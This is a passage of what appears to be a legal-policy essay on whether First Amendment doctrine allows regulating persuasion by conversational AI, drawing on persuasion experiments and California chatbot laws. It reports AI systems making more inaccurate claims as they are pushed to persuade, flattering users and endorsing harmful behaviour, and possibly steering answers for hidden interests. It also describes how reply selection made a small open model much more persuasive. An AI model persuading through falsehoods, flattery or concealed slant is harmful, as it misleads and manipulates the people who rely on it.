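*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had similar results, though it compared AI systems with one another instead of with people. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. An instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive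 as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI little more persuasive in these studies, though many people worry about it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that giving the models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion, added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring in two American studies.

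The two teams disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, while Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg's study is larger and is probably the better guide to current models. The size of the difference matters a lot to anyone planning a campaign, because a short message is much easier to deliver than a conversation.

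### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that larger models were more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further. Post-training, the additional training that shapes how a finished model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

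The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, the same level as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company.

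These methods usually made the models less accurate. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. Under those conditions, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

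Lying does not seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one of them to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the number of claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce dozens of facts for one position runs out of good ones.

False positions are harder to argue for with true claims, so requiring accuracy would restrain some persuaders far more than others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made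 it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

These findings make it harder to justify regulating AI persuasion as manipulation. The most effective technique is giving people reasons and evidence, which free-speech law protects more firmly than almost anything else and which does not in itself bypass anyone's judgment. But 37 claims are difficult to check in 14 minutes, and participants mostly failed to notice which ones were false.

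### From opinions to money and votes

Most of these experiments measured only what people said they thought, but the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more.

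The researchers describe this as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain. Linch objects that the stakes were fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. That seems right, since giving away part of a bonus that arrived a few minutes ago is easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

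Experiments on elections are closer to what worries lawmakers. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and people in all three countries knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Three rounds of messages moved Americans 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

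The effects were larger elsewhere. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. A chatbot arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also had a double-digit effect. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, while few people have a settled view on regulating psychedelics.

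Lin and colleagues also told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points without this instruction and by 2.5 points with it. Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, this difference supports the idea that chatbots persuade through information. However, the same instruction made no significant difference to the vote for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney.

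Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale. Another AI assigned the scores and could have been biased, but 801 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, reviewed 80 of its ratings and on average agreed with each one.

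When a chatbot raises someone's agreement with a policy by 12 points, she changes sides if she moves from 45 to 57 but still opposes the policy if she moves from 20 to 32. Even people who change sides may not vote, or may vote on some other issue. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. After the pro-Harris chat, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and after the pro-Trump chat, the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4. These figures still measure intentions, which people stated just after the conversation and often well before they could vote.

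The chatbots also raised people's stated likelihood of voting when they argued for a candidate the person already supported. That likelihood had little room to rise, since the median American participant already claimed to be 100% certain to vote. Surveys like this one are a poor test of whether a chatbot could get an unenthusiastic supporter to the polls.

### Five to ten months later

Like most persuasion, AI persuasion fades. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 study of 19 models, and about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment.

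In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again. About two-thirds of the people from the first three experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

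After these months, AI's lead over people was 1.5 points. An experimenter might be impressed that a single conversation with a stranger still had any effect, but a campaign manager would probably conclude that the conversation should take place in the last week before the vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

The follow-up helps answer the objection that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. If so, the effect should have vanished once participants forgot the conversation.

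### What a million conversations cost

AI differs most from a human workforce in the cost of reaching a large audience. A million 14-minute conversations would take people about 233,000 hours. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned, that would cost nearly £33 million. Few campaigns would pay that rate, but even at the £12 an hour that ordinary Prolific workers earned, it would cost £2.8 million.

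The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and about six and a half replies per conversation, or roughly 1,900 words. A million conversations would take 1.9 billion words, which is about 2.5 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that developers charge for). At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the text would cost about $64,000. The real bill would be higher because the model has to process the conversation so far before each reply, but even ten times that figure is well under $1 million.

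This comparison leaves out the audience, who also spend 233,000 hours. AI does not reduce that time. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, a campaign that paid its audience would spend £2.8 million, many times the cost of the text.

Most campaigns do not pay their audience, but they still have to reach it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving of between a quarter and a half is much smaller than the saving on writing alone, because reaching people was already expensive before AI and remains so even when the writing costs almost nothing.

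### Getting anyone to reply

Persuading people outside an experiment also requires holding their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections and found very few. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% responded. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

At that response rate, a campaign would have to text about 59 million people to get a million conversations. A campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies. If those conversations worked as well as the ones in the American election experiment, the campaign would change about 240 to 360 votes. That could decide a very close race for a state legislature, but it would rarely matter in a larger one. The estimate is probably too high, because it treats the effect as permanent and ignores any effort by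 the other side.

Tadepalli also argues that the election results are evidence against AI persuasion. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, but polls underestimated Democrats in key races. This evidence is weaker because the experiments found that AI persuades best in conversation, and these were advertisements. An effect of a few hundred votes would also not be visible in national polling errors.

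Linch reaches a similar conclusion, placing today's AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. The experiments measured a narrower skill, using only text to persuade strangers who had agreed in advance to spend time on a conversation. Someone's doctor or sister might do better than any of the humans in these studies, and a good salesperson might do better by voice.

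The researchers acknowledge some of these limits and add that people may learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as coming from AI, although labels have not made such messages less persuasive so far. The low response rate is a problem mainly for campaigns that must approach strangers. It matters much less if a company's assistant, which people already consult every day, gives answers that lean one way.

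## Is anything scarce in AI persuasion?

Justice White's argument in *Red Lion* started from the premises that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one and that stations interfered with each other's signals. Neither problem arises with chatbots, because a second campaign can start one without garbling the first campaign's messages, and no official has to decide who gets to run one. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case about cable television, Justice Kennedy gave shortage and interference as the reasons broadcasters receive weaker protection. He refused to extend that weaker protection to cable because cable had neither problem.

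The closest thing to spectrum in AI is computing power. Chips and electricity are limited, but prices can ration them, just as Coase argued prices could ration frequencies. Persuasion also uses very little computing power, since the text for a million conversations would cost a campaign perhaps $64,000. The original scarcity rationale therefore fails the first condition of the four-part test. Reviving it for AI would require finding something else that is scarce.

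### Listeners' time

In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), the law professor Tim Wu proposes that attention is scarce. He starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". According to Wu, the judges who shaped modern free-speech law in the 1920s assumed that few people would speak in public, that listeners had time to hear them, and that the main danger was a government punishing speakers. Now almost anyone can publish, and someone who wants to silence a critic can drown them out with other speech.

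Wu's main example is China. He cites an estimate by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Most avoid argument and praise the country to change the subject. As many as two million people may be paid to post for the Communist Party. In the United States in 2017, someone used bots to submit comments to the FCC opposing its net neutrality rules, under the names of more than 100,000 real people.

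Wu wrote before chatbots could argue well, and AI has since made flooding much cheaper. If each of those 448 million comments took 50 tokens, a model charging $25 per million tokens could write a year's worth for about $560,000. Unlike flooding, the persuasion in the experiments took about 14 minutes of a willing person's time per conversation. AI makes the text cheaper but doesn't give people more time, so attention is scarce even though chatbots face no shortage of broadcast frequencies.

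But attention has always been scarce. Wu himself says that newspapers and broadcasters were reselling their audiences' attention long before the internet. Novels, billboards and phone calls from relatives also take up time, and people's time was already limited when the First Amendment was ratified in 1791. Judge Bork's objection to the argument from scarce frequencies applies even more strongly here. If a shortage of attention justified special rules, a legislature might also limit the length of books.

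A difference of degree could still matter. Towns may limit sound trucks, even though every speaker makes some noise, because above a certain volume nobody else can be heard. For AI, the comparable question is where machine-written text interferes with other people's speech the way a second signal interfered with a radio station in 1926. An agency's public comment file is a good candidate, because officials are supposed to read it and 100,000 fake comments make the real ones hard to find. A council member's inbox in the week before the school vote is another.

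The attention argument applies poorly to a private conversation with the campaign's chatbot, which takes 14 minutes of a resident's evening but doesn't drown anybody out, and which she can end by closing the window. The argument does support limits on volume in shared places, such as one comment per verified person or a cap on how often an account can post. But there is no reason to confine those limits to AI, because two thousand people paid to follow a script can also fill an inbox.

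Frankfurter thought radio needed a commission because stations could not share the spectrum by themselves, but listeners already allocate their own attention. In *Listeners' Choices*, Grimmelmann (2019) describes speech as a matching problem in which speakers and listeners choose each other, and he finds that courts consistently honor the listeners' choices. If he is right, scarce attention is a much stronger reason to give people better filters than to have an agency decide what deserves their time.

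The argument can even count against regulation. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who wrote a sympathetic reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that audiences take in only a few key messages from any communication. Courts therefore consider how a required disclosure affects the rest of a speaker's message. If a chatbot had to begin with ten warnings, they would use up some of the attention they were meant to protect.

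Wu would allow Congress to go further and treat social media platforms with significant market power as public trustees, with duties to police fake users, remove propaganda bots and promote healthy debate. He recognizes that such a law could amount to a fairness doctrine for social media, which he opposes as too hard to administer and too easy to manipulate, but he doesn't think the First Amendment should forbid it. His reading of the First Amendment was more plausible in 2017 than it has been since *Moody*, where the majority said government may not rebalance private debate. A duty to remove fake accounts might survive because it concerns who is posting, whereas a duty to promote healthy debate would require an official to decide what counts as healthy.

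### Access to the strongest models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that contests of persuasion could depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign with a better model might then beat a rival with a stronger case or more talented advocates. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and they could decide which positions those models will argue. If all of them served the campaign for the new school and turned away its opponents, the opponents would have only volunteers to argue against AI. White worried similarly about station owners who aired only people they agreed with.

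Several companies would have to act to bring this about. Four companies supplied the models for those experiments, so a campaign that one of them rejected could try the others. All four might adopt the same policy, since they face similar pressures. But the campaign could also download an open-weight model, which its developer cannot take back. The best open-weight models trail the strongest commercial models by some months.

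Those months probably give a limited advantage. The 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart would be large in a close race, but it is well below AI's lead over ordinary people. A lagging campaign can also recover part of such a gap by having its model choose among draft replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small open model. That method helped the leading companies' models less, possibly because their drafts were more alike. A developer that kept a much stronger model for its own use would be harder to match, because nobody else could buy or download an equivalent.

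The experiments also gave each listener only one persuader, while an election has at least two sides. Suppose one campaign's model moves people 13 points and the other's moves them 9.5. If the effects simply cancel, the better model gains its side only 3.5 points. But they may not cancel so simply, because the last conversation before the vote may count for more, and many people won't sit through both. The side with the truer case may also do better, since models have more trouble defending false positions when they have to be accurate.

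Outside elections, often nobody argues the other side, as when a shop's chatbot sells a mattress or a scammer's chatbot asks for a bank transfer. AI may be most dangerous in these cases, but giving every persuader equal access to the best models would not help the person being persuaded.

Concentration could be a problem even if no company has refused anybody. Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, argues that a democracy needs a speech environment in which people can cast informed votes, deliberate and take part in politics. She thinks this environment should protect four interests: freedom to speak and listen, exposure to a range of views, reliable information, and freedom from domination. Domination, a term she takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, means someone can interfere arbitrarily in your choices. A company that could tilt millions of answers would have that power even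 if it never used it.

Dawood, writing about social media, names Apple, Google and Meta as the main gatekeepers. She concedes that three networks once controlled American television news. She thinks the difference now is mostly in how the gatekeepers behave. They apply fewer journalistic standards, tailor what each person sees, and earn money from engagement. These are serious complaints, but they concern conduct and incentives and depend little on a shortage of outlets. She also cites evidence that observers overstate how much misinformation most users in North America and Europe encounter.

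Courts have not accepted concentration as a substitute for scarcity. In 1994 the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that broadcast regulation was based on a dysfunctional market, and that the cable market was dysfunctional too. Justice Kennedy answered that the broadcasting cases rested on the physical limits of the medium, and that merely asserting a market failure does not weaken First Amendment protection. He added that laws singling out part of the press always get closer scrutiny than ordinary antitrust law, which applies to every industry. Ordinary competition law is therefore the safest tool against concentration among AI suppliers. Dawood notes that Justice Kagan, in *Moody*, also named competition law as a legitimate way to protect people's access to many sources.

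Trouillard would get around the problem through a bargain with platforms. They benefit from legal privileges, above all Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. She would make that protection conditional on public-service duties supervised by a federal agency. The bargain fits chatbots badly because a chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer may not have this protection to trade. An agency that could withdraw a company's legal protection would also have leverage much like the FCC's over broadcasters.

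### The only wire into the home

The best substitute for the scarcity argument comes from the second half of the *Turner* litigation. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. A system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to use up to a third of its channels to carry local commercial stations that asked, generally for free. Separate rules covered public stations.

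Congress had found that over 60 percent of households with a television subscribed to cable, and that most of those households did not or could not receive broadcasts any other way. Almost every cable company had a local monopoly, because of franchising rules and the cost of building a second network, so it could cut a local station off from most of its viewers. It also had a reason to do so, because it competed with local stations for advertising. If enough stations failed as a result, the 40 percent of households without cable would lose free television.

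Cable companies and cable channels sued, relying on *Tornillo*. Kennedy replied that a newspaper, even one with a secure local monopoly, cannot stop its readers from getting other publications, but a cable company controlled the line into the house and could silence a competitor "with a mere flick of the switch". The carriage rules also differed from Florida's right of reply because they applied regardless of what the cable company said. They helped every local station that met the conditions, whatever its opinions. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

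The government still had to show that the harm was real, so the case went back for another 18 months of fact-finding. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by 5 votes to 4. The rules had put broadcast stations on 5,880 additional channels, and cable companies were already carrying stations on another 30,006 by choice. The evidence was mixed, since the number of broadcast stations had kept growing in the years without such rules. Justice Kennedy asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence.

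Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the dissenters, argued that the U.S. Supreme Court had an independent duty to test those findings and to check that the rules fitted their purpose. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast the fifth vote to uphold the rules, relied on their benefit to households without cable, not on the argument about unfair competition.

### Is a default assistant a gateway?

Most people today can get around a chatbot more easily than a cable subscriber could get around the cable wire. A resident who distrusts one assistant's answer about the school can open another in a few seconds, or read the local paper. A cable subscriber in 1992 needed an antenna and a switch, which the Court did not consider an adequate alternative. Many people will probably stay with whatever assistant came with their phone. But plenty of people in Miami presumably read only the *Herald*, and the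 Court still struck down Florida's law.

The comparison to a cable company fits better for whoever controls the device. A company that runs a phone's operating system and app store can keep a rival assistant off the phone. If it also makes its own assistant, it has the cable company's motive to do so as well as its power. The same is true of a messaging network that admits only its owner's chatbot.

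An assistant could also become a gateway between publishers and readers. Suppose most people stopped visiting news sites and asked an assistant for local news instead. A newspaper that the assistant never mentioned would be in roughly the position of a station that the cable company dropped. Like households without cable, readers who still went to the paper directly might suffer too, if it lost so much revenue that it cut its reporting. This is plausible, but the cable rules rested on three years of hearings and a long trial record, and lawmakers would need comparable evidence about assistants.

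Even with that evidence, a carriage rule would be hard to extend to the answers themselves. Kennedy described cable companies as conduits that passed channels along unedited, and he saw little risk that viewers would mistake a station's views for the company's. An assistant writes each answer, usually under its maker's brand, so requiring it to carry an argument means requiring it to write one. Requiring an app store to admit a rival assistant is close to *Turner*, while requiring the store owner's assistant to argue against the school is close to *Tornillo*. Similarly, a duty on developers to sell both campaigns access to a model on equal terms, with each using it under its own name, looks more like the cable rules than a duty to make the developer's own chatbot argue for both would.

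### Opening the gate without choosing the speakers

If the problem is control of a gateway, suitable rules would let people and competitors get past it. A phone maker might have to admit rival assistants on the same terms as its own and let the phone's owner choose the default. A developer might have to let users move their history to another assistant, so they could switch without starting again. Dawood discusses a similar rule for social media, on the theory that platforms that mistreat users would lose them to healthier ones. She also warns that people with more control may use it to avoid opposing views.

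Congress could also limit the gatekeeper's size or its favoritism. The 1992 law required the FCC to cap how many subscribers one cable company could reach, and how many of its channels it could give to programmers it partly owned, according to a Justice Department (2000) brief. A comparable rule for AI might stop a company that controls access to users from reserving all of that access for its own assistant.

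None of this would justify a rule about which opinions an assistant expresses. Suppose one company did control the route to most people, and its assistant favored every school bond. If an agency ordered the assistant to be balanced, somebody would have to decide what a balanced answer about school bonds is, and the public would still depend on one source. Admitting a second assistant would reduce that dependence without any official having to read the answers. Similarly, if attention or access to models were scarce, a cap on posts or a duty to sell to both campaigns would work without anyone judging what the posts or the campaigns say.

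The cable rules survived because they were neutral in this way. Religious and secular stations qualified, as did English- and Spanish-language ones. Kennedy explained that courts apply strict scrutiny to a law favoring some speakers over others when the preference depends on what they say. The challengers argued that the preference for broadcasters did depend on content, because the FCC regulates what broadcasters air. Kennedy answered that the FCC had very little influence over programs, but said the argument might carry more weight if the agency's control became more intrusive.

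After the FCC's treatment of ABC in 2026, his answer is less reassuring. That treatment also suggests how an access rule for AI could go wrong. If Congress gave the right to appear on every phone only to assistants that an agency had certified as neutral, the rule would resemble the one in *Turner*, but the agency would be choosing the speakers.

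## Does AI persuasion reach people in ways they cannot avoid?

The argument in *Pacifica* was about people at home who heard something they had not asked for. Whether it also holds for AI depends on how the conversation starts. The resident voting on the school bond might open the campaign's chatbot to hear its case. The campaign might instead use an agent, an AI system that acts without step-by-step instructions, to text her unprompted. Or she might ask her usual assistant to explain her property tax bill and get an answer that makes the bond sound like a bargain.

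The pervasiveness rationale fails for a chatbot that a user opens herself. She chose to seek out its argument, as the web users in *Reno* chose to seek out pages. She also knows whose chatbot it is and can leave by closing the window. If the chatbot is unusually persuasive, that may be a reason to worry about it, but it does not make the chatbot intrusive.

### An agent nobody invited

The agent that texts her is much closer to the Carlin broadcast, but the law on unwanted mail is a better guide to it than the law on radio. Under a 1967 federal law, a householder who received an advertisement he considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to him and take his name off its lists. Mailing companies sued, and in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a mailer's right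 to communicate must stop "at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

The householder alone decided what was provocative, and no official could overrule him even if he objected to a catalog of dry goods. Burger thought this helped the law, because it kept the government from judging what was in the mail. He added that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient, which suggests that the principle extends beyond advertising.

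The government may not make that choice for everyone, though. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Court struck down a federal ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. It considered having to throw away unwanted mail an acceptable burden. It had reasoned similarly in 1943 about an Ohio city's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. The city could punish a caller who ignored a householder's wish to be left alone, but it could not assume that every householder had that wish.

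A law requiring AI agents to stop contacting anyone who tells them to stop would therefore have a strong legal basis, even if it covered political messages. A ban on all uninvited political messages from agents would be much harder to defend in court.

The right to refuse in *Rowan* depends on the sender having a name and keeping it. An agent can write from a new account each time, and a campaign can run thousands of agents, so a person could spend more effort refusing messages than she would have spent reading them. She also can't refuse an agent she doesn't recognize as an agent, such as one that poses as a local parent on a neighborhood forum. The right to refuse therefore only works if agents have to disclose what they are and who sent them. Congress could go further and require consent in advance, as it already does for some automated calls.

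So far there is little sign that people have trouble avoiding AI persuasion. In the one campaign whose response rate Tadepalli reports, more than 98% of the voters texted did not reply. Reading and ignoring a text is a small intrusion. It would matter more if messages came daily from dozens of senders, or by voice, and it is reasonable to plan for that. But a legislature that had to prove present harm would have little evidence.

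### The assistant with something to add

The assistant that explains a tax bill is the hardest case. The resident chose to hear an explanation of her taxes, though on a simple reading of *Reno* she chose whatever the assistant told her, because she opened the application. Similarly, a patient who goes to a doctor agrees to hear medical advice, but does not agree to hear recommendations that a drug company is paying the doctor to make.

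She also can't easily protect herself by leaving, because steering may work without her noticing. A radio listener notices a swear word and can switch off before the next one. A general warning when she installs the app would not tell her which answers are slanted. Justice Stevens had a similar doubt in *Pacifica* about warnings at the start of a program.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used simulated conversations to study how often AI assistants try to persuade people who only want help. They took the ten most popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of things, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and the assistant was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 or DeepSeek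 V3. They ran every combination with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five assistants, labeled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the assistants' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the assistants' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Framing, which means presenting something to emphasize one side of it, was second at 34.3%. People relied more on negative emotion and personal experience, and only people made threats.

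The rate of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the list counts giving reasons as a persuasive technique. An assistant that explains why the sky is blue is therefore likely to be marked as persuading, and logical appeals were most common, at 82%, in the forum where people ask for simple explanations. The assistants also tend to write long, structured replies, which leave more room for a technique to appear. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that they counted techniques without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. Their users were simulated, and newer models have replaced most of the five they tested.

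The audit is more informative about how the replies varied. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Instructing the models to persuade made framing 18.4 percentage points more common and reduced prompts for the user to reflect to only 3.7% of replies. Ordinary assistants therefore behave differently from the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, so those experiments may be a poor guide to everyday use. Qwen3 used more affirmation and emotional appeals, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence, which suggests that developers' training decisions affect how their models influence people.

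The evidence of an effect is better for flattery. *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced they had been right. They also trusted the flattering AI more. These users had asked for advice about a quarrel rather than reassurance, and they would have had little reason to complain.

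Commercial steering is harder to study because transcripts rarely record what people did next. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 real shopping conversations. The assistants offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 52 of them, and never advised anyone to drop or postpone the purchase. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that sells AI marketing services, cautions that the sample can't show how often assistants persuade people. Most of the shoppers presumably wanted suggestions.

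Unrequested influence alone can't justify regulation, because teachers, encyclopedias and friends all exert it. A resident who asks a friend about her taxes may well hear about the school bond too. The stronger complaint is about hidden interests, as when a company is secretly paid to make the assistant favor the bond. That is a problem of concealment more than intrusion, so a rule should require disclosure instead of keeping the subject out of the conversation. If nobody paid for the slant or noticed it, there is nothing to disclose, and testing the models for slants would help more.

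### Pressure inside the conversation

A person can also agree to a conversation and then find it hard to end without saying yes. American courts have dealt with this in cases about sales pitches by professionals.

In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's indefinite suspension of Albert Ohralik, a lawyer who had solicited two 18-year-old car accident victims in person. He visited the driver while she lay in traction in the hospital, and her passenger at home on the day the passenger was discharged. Both agreed to let him represent them, then soon tried to back out. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that an advertisement leaves people free to take it or leave it, while a lawyer soliciting in person may press for an immediate answer, with no chance to compare or reflect. Such meetings usually have no witnesses, so Ohio could forbid them without proving harm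 in each case.

Scott Fane, a Florida accountant, wanted to telephone businesses and arrange meetings to offer his services. Florida banned accountants from soliciting clients this way, relying on *Ohralik*. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down the ban 8–1. Justice Kennedy explained that accountants, unlike lawyers, are not trained to persuade. Fane's prospects were also experienced executives who would meet him in their own offices, when it suited them, and who usually had an accountant already. Florida had offered no studies or anecdotes showing that such calls led to fraud or pressure. The Court held that a state can't restrict commercial speech on "mere speculation or conjecture", and must show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it.

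Conversational AI has something in common with both men. It is a better persuader than most lawyers, and it can answer each objection immediately. It also became less persuasive when researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, which fits Powell's concern about time to reflect. But a chatbot is not physically present, and a user can leave mid-sentence without being rude or come back tomorrow after asking somebody else. The conversation also leaves a transcript, so a state can investigate abuses afterward and has less need to ban the practice in advance.

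The analogy is strongest when the chatbot can close a deal before the conversation ends, especially with somebody who is ill, grieving or frightened. It is weak for elections, because a voter normally has days or weeks to hear the other side, and much of the effect wears off in the meantime. The law also treats commercial and political solicitation differently. On the same day as *Ohralik*, in *In re Primus*, the Court protected a lawyer who had written to a woman offering her free help from the American Civil Liberties Union in suing over her sterilization. The Court held that because the lawyer was pursuing a political cause and not a fee, the possibility of undue influence was not enough to justify punishing her.

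Judges may also doubt that interactivity is special. California argued in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that it made violent video games different, and Justice Scalia answered that children had been reading choose-your-own-adventure books since at least 1969. But a chatbot that a seller has instructed to get a signature is more like the lawyer in *Ohralik* than like such a book, because the seller is using it to get something from the user.

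Interactive pressure is thus a better basis than pervasiveness for regulating chatbots that sell things, because it applies even when the user started the conversation. But human salespeople also use such pressure, so it gives little support to rules for AI alone. A federal rule already lets people cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days, and a legislature could give the same right to people who buy from a persistent chatbot or a persistent human on the telephone.

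### Children and companion chatbots

Stevens's second reason in *Pacifica* was that broadcasts reach children who are too young to judge them. Children can open a chatbot as easily as they can turn on a radio. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, about half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, which are built to maintain a relationship with the user, and 11% use them daily. Several families, including Megan Garcia's in Florida, have sued over children's deaths.

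California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in 2025. It defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so a shop's sales bot would usually not be covered, but the committee's staff think general assistants such as ChatGPT can qualify. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, companies must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

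Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that same year because he feared it would amount to banning chatbots for minors. On September 10, 2026, he signed a compromise, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it.

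The new law replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with a much longer list, most of which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a child's account starts with push notifications off, no long-term memory of past conversations, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to be human or conscious, encouraging emotional reliance, or asking for money to keep the relationship going. They may not use a child's personal information to target advertising in the chat, though recommendations the child explicitly requests do not count as advertising.

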